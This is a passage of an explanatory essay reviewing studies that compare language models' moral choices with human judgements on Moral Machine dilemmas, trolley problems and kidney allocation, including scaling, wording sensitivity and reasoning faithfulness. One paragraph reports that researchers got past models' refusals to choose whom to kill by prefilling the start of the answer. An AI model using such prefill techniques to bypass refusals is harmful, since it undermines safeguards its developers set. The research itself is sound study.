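### Modelling the reasons

A different approach is to model how people reach a judgement and have the machine reason in a similar way. In 2025, Sydney Levine and colleagues proposed one version, called resource-rational contractualism. Contractualists hold that an act is right if it fits an agreement that the people affected would reach under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement takes much effort, so people and machines need shortcuts. "Resource-rational" means that they should put more effort into cases where a mistake would matter more, and less effort into cases where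 a simple rule will do.

In a queue at a sandwich counter, the rule "wait your turn" usually works without anyone having to think about it. If a customer who has already paid steps to the front to ask for a napkin, she breaks the rule, but the others in the queue would probably agree to let her, since it delays them by only a few seconds and any of them might need a napkin next time. They would not agree if she wanted to order lunch for ten. A survey could show that people approve in the first case and object in the second. A model of the agreement would also explain why, and researchers could apply it to a case that no survey had included.

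The same reasoning, applied to cars, might separate attributes that the Moral Machine treats alike. People who didn't know whether they would be in the larger or the smaller group could agree to a rule that saves more lives, because it improves everyone's chances. Men would have no obvious reason to accept a rule that favours women. Age is more complicated. A rule that favours the young could benefit each person early in life and disadvantage them later, but people who are already old when the rule comes in would only lose by it. Contractualism doesn't settle this dispute, but it clarifies what the dispute is about, which can't be learned from the Moral Machine's effect of 0.49 for age.

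The answers depend heavily on who takes part in the imagined agreement and what they know. A designer who leaves out pedestrians, or assumes that everybody is equally afraid of dying, will get a different rule. Kierans and colleagues also point out that researchers have no shared set of correctly worked examples for checking whether a program has applied a moral theory properly, and no general method for finding the morally relevant features of a new situation. Even if psychologists showed that people reason by imagining agreements, that would not settle whether they should.

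Thomson's case of the Mayor would make a good test. The Moral Machine could describe the convalescent on the disused track only as one pedestrian who is there legally. A contractualist program could factor in the Mayor's promise that no trolley would come, if it classified the promise as relevant. It would then have to predict that some people think he may turn the trolley anyway, and account for why they give the promise less weight than Thomson did.

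## Language models compared with human judgements

Researchers also use people's answers to moral dilemmas to evaluate language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give a model dilemmas that people have already judged and compare the two sets of choices. They often call a close match "alignment", but a model's choices could match people's for several reasons other than shared values.

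### Measuring the distance

In the Moral Machine version of this test, a program generates thousands of dilemmas by varying the attributes of the two groups, and the model says whom the car should spare. Researchers then calculate the effect of each attribute on the model's choices, just as Awad's team did for people. This gives them two lists of numbers, or vectors, and they measure the gap with the Euclidean distance:

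D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + …]

Here m₁ is the effect of the first attribute on the model's choices, and h₁ is its effect on people's choices. The table gives an invented example with two attributes.

| | Effect of being young | Effect of crossing legally | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| **Model A** | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| **Model B** | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.50 |

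Model A exaggerates both human preferences, by 0.3 and 0.4, so its distance from people is √(0.09 + 0.16), or 0.5. Model B matches people exactly on age but tends to spare pedestrians who cross illegally, and its distance is also 0.5. Readers therefore need the separate effects to see how a model differs from people.

A short distance between a model's judgements and people's isn't necessarily desirable either. The effect of age in the Moral Machine was 0.49, so a model that ignored age, as the German rules require, would be at least 0.49 away from people.

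### Larger models come closer

In a January 2026 study, Takemoto measured this distance for 75 model configurations, counting different sizes, versions and modes of a model separately. They included Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude models and had between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Takemoto tested most of them on 10,000 dilemmas, but used 5,000 for reasoning models, which are slower because they work through a problem at length before answering.

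Larger models' judgements were closer to people's, and the distance was roughly proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters would reduce the distance by about 21%, and halving it would take about a thousand times as many. Size explained only half of the variation, though the larger models differed less from one another.

Reasoning helped small models most. Takemoto's fitted coefficients imply that it reduces the distance from human judgements by about 30% in a model with one billion parameters, by 9% at 100 billion and not at all at 1,000 billion. Newer models were no closer to human judgements than older ones of the same size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so there was little time for a trend to appear. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are outside estimates, because their makers don't publish them.

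Takemoto suggests that designers could use the curve to weigh computing costs against "ethical reliability". The curve is too weak a basis for that, because its benchmark is a set of forced choices by website visitors, most of them Western, and people reject some of those choices when offered a third option.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

In an older study, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (July 2024), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested whether the language of the question affects models' answers. They wrote 460 dilemmas based on the Moral Machine and used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages. With the two options in both orders, this made 98,440 versions. The 19 models included GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen.

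The researchers recorded how often each model spared, for example, the young over the old. They measured each model's distance from human preferences across six such attributes, so the largest possible distance was √6, or about 2.45. Only Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B had an overall distance below 0.6, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 25 percentage points on each attribute. GPT-4o mini was the furthest from people because its preferences were close to all or nothing; for example, it spared humans over pets every time.

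Jin and colleagues say that GPT-4o mini lacked diversity. This may be partly because their settings removed the randomness from the models' answers. Without randomness, a model that leaned 60 to 40 towards sparing women in every dilemma would spare them every time. But Llama 3.1 70B gave more mixed answers under the same settings, so the settings can't explain the whole difference between the two models.

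Llama 3.1 70B's judgements varied by language. It spared pets more often in Georgian and Filipino than in most other languages, and the distance between its judgements and people's was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. The distance was no greater in languages with few speakers (it was 0.37 in Luxembourgish). These figures are rough, because the researchers had to match languages to countries and used the same Spanish answers for both Spain and Mexico.

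Many models refused to choose whom to kill. The researchers got round this by writing the start of the answer themselves, so the model only had to complete a sentence about whom the car should save. Some recorded preferences therefore come from models that would otherwise have declined to answer.

### One kidney and two patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025; presented at FAccT 2026) compared nine language models with participants in earlier studies of kidney allocation. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

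In one experiment, language models and 289 people chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each patient was young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and either healthy or in remission from skin cancer, which gives eight patients and 28 possible pairs. The researchers ran each model 30 times. People usually put age first, but could prefer an older patient if the younger one drank frequently and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. Two other versions of Gemini ranked all eight patients in the same order as people did, so Hosseini's statement in a university news report that the models "fixate on a single factor" is too sweeping (Fetzer 2026, *Who gets the kidney?*).

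In another experiment, each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times. People gave the less popular answer 17% of the time, while most models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that models fail to represent human disagreement. But running one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people, and the individuals in Boerstler's study mostly repeated their answers. The researchers reply that a hospital using one model would get that model's answers repeatedly, so the lack of variety matters. This is a good reason not to let one model decide, but it doesn't show that the model is more rigid than a single doctor.

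The models also rarely gave undecided answers. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the scenarios, while the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less than people did. Replacing the coin with "I need more information" made little difference. Hosseini suggests that people may flip a coin to avoid responsibility for the choice, in which case a model that flipped more coins would resemble people more closely without having better judgement.

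Whether a model seems to agree with people depends heavily on the cases. When one patient was better off on every attribute, over 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. In the controversial cases, most models often favoured the patient whom most people had turned down. These models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life and hours of work after the transplant, and less to time already spent waiting.

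The researchers also trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. Qwen 3 14B improved most, from predicting 58% of new decisions correctly to 77%. A decision tree, essentially a flow chart fitted to the same data, predicted 78% correctly. Because a decision tree can reach this accuracy without sharing human values, the accuracy alone does not show that a language model shares them.

### Matching the average, or remembering it

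A model can match the human average without resembling any human. Suppose the effect of age is 0.9 for half the population and 0.1 for the other half. A model with an effect of 0.5 has a distance of zero from the average, but it differs by 0.4 from every person. A model that matches the average can also choose differently from people in the same dilemmas, because the effects measure only how often an attribute made a difference.

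The models' training data may also have included the published results. Takemoto argues that memory can't explain the close matches, since the program created new combinations of attributes that were unlikely to appear word for word in any training data. But a model could have memorised the findings without having seen the dilemmas. Journalists and academics have written a great deal about the Moral Machine, and a model that had learned that people spare humans, larger groups and the young could apply this to any new combination. Larger models usually memorise more, so this explanation also predicts that their judgements will be closer to people's. Researchers could test it by surveying people about attributes with no published results, and giving the models the same dilemmas before releasing the answers.

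### Models and wording

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers to Switch and Footbridge than GPT-4o did. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test in March 2026 with four OpenAI models and several wordings. The original prompt named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" One variant described the scene instead of naming the problem, and another asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The table shows how many answers out of 100 were "yes" for each wording.

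| Model | Switch: original | Switch: described | Switch: permissible? | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

With the original wording, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer to Switch 69% of the time, so its 14% does not mean that it opposed turning the trolley. Himmelreich thinks that "Should I" made the question sound like a request for advice and triggered the model's safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the described version used the same question and got 100%.

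GPT-4o mini's answers are an even better reason for caution. The model answered "yes" to Switch even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of yes and no. A study using only the original prompt would have recorded complete agreement with the human majority. Asking about the same act in both positive and negated wording, as *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) does, can reveal this problem.

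A model's answers can also change when the wording of the prompt stays the same. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original Switch prompt 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% nine days later, although OpenAI reported the same model version on both dates. Himmelreich suspects the cause was a change in the software around the model, such as a safety filter.

The kidney results also depended on the set-up. The models could normally see their earlier answers. When the researchers removed this record, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put age first instead of drinking. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, in stories about everyday conflicts, the format of the question influenced whether models blamed the narrator, even when the conflict stayed the same.

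People's answers also depend on wording, so this sensitivity doesn't distinguish models from people. Like people, all four models approved of acting in Switch more often than in Footbridge, whichever wording Himmelreich used. The ranking of the two cases is more trustworthy than the level of approval for both models and people.

### Right answers and their reasons

Even when a model consistently answers "yes", its answer doesn't show why it gave it. In an August 2026 position paper, Kierans and colleagues argue that researchers often measure what a model treats as important and then claim to have measured its moral reasoning. Caring about harm, for example, is compatible with different moral theories. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do. All three might score high on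 a questionnaire about harm and still disagree about Footbridge.

Kierans and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Nunes and others, in which models answered consistently within each of two questionnaires, one about abstract values and one about concrete wrongs, but their answers to the two conflicted. They recommend grading a model's argument separately from its verdict, which is difficult to do well. A test called MoReBench awards points for each consideration a model covers and adjusts for length to avoid rewarding padding. Kierans and colleagues object that a model can then score well with a short answer that reveals little of its reasoning.

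The stated argument may also have little to do with what produced the answer. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, gave that model 31 versions of the trolley problem, once each. It recommended intervening in 19, recommended against it in one and gave no definite answer in 11. The researchers also examined which of its internal units, or neurons, were most active. Only about 5% of the neurons they recorded had descriptions related to ethics, though some of these ranked near the top. Another AI system had written the descriptions, and the researchers did not switch any neurons off to see whether the verdict changed. They therefore don't claim to know which neurons produced the verdicts. (People often can't explain their own verdicts either.)

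### Options outside the two on offer

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (June 2026), Choi, Yang and colleagues tested whether language models look for a way out of a dilemma, as a sensible person would when facing a real one. None of their 307 dilemmas is a trolley case. About half come from film plots, and the rest are situations that an AI system might face. The researchers added two options to each original pair. One was a compromise, which keeps something from both sides, and the other was a "reframed" option, which changes the problem, for instance by involving someone the original options left out. Five people judged each dilemma, as did 15 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

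| Who wrote the added options | People chose an added option | Models chose one, on average |
|---|---|---|
| People (164 dilemmas) | 60% | 41% |
| GPT-5 (143 dilemmas) | 62% | 82% |
| All 307 dilemmas | 61% | 60% |

The models and people appear to agree almost perfectly in the bottom row only because it averages two large differences in opposite directions. The models chose GPT-5's options twice as often as human-written ones, perhaps because they favour text written in a model's style. People chose the added options about equally often in both sets, which makes it less likely that the gap arose because the two sets belonged to different dilemmas.

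Choi and colleagues emphasise that models agreed with people more when people chose an added option. The models chose an added option in about 67% of those dilemmas, and an original option in 50% of the dilemmas where people chose an original one. However, a model that chose added options in a random 60% of dilemmas would agree with people 60% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. Most of the apparent agreement therefore reflects how often the models chose added options overall.

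Models were better than people at inventing options. Evaluators compared reframed options from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3.5 122B and people, and preferred GPT-5's in 68% of its comparisons and the human ones in 24%. On feasibility alone, GPT-5 and people were about equal (44% and 43%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best (59%). Nobody tried the options in practice, so some of the attractive ones might not work.

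Adding an option can also change answers to the trolley problem. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment by Di Nucci in which people became much less willing to turn the trolley once they could sacrifice themselves instead. A model that agrees with most people about the two-option version of Switch might therefore disagree with them about the three-option version, where "I" would have to mean something different for the model.
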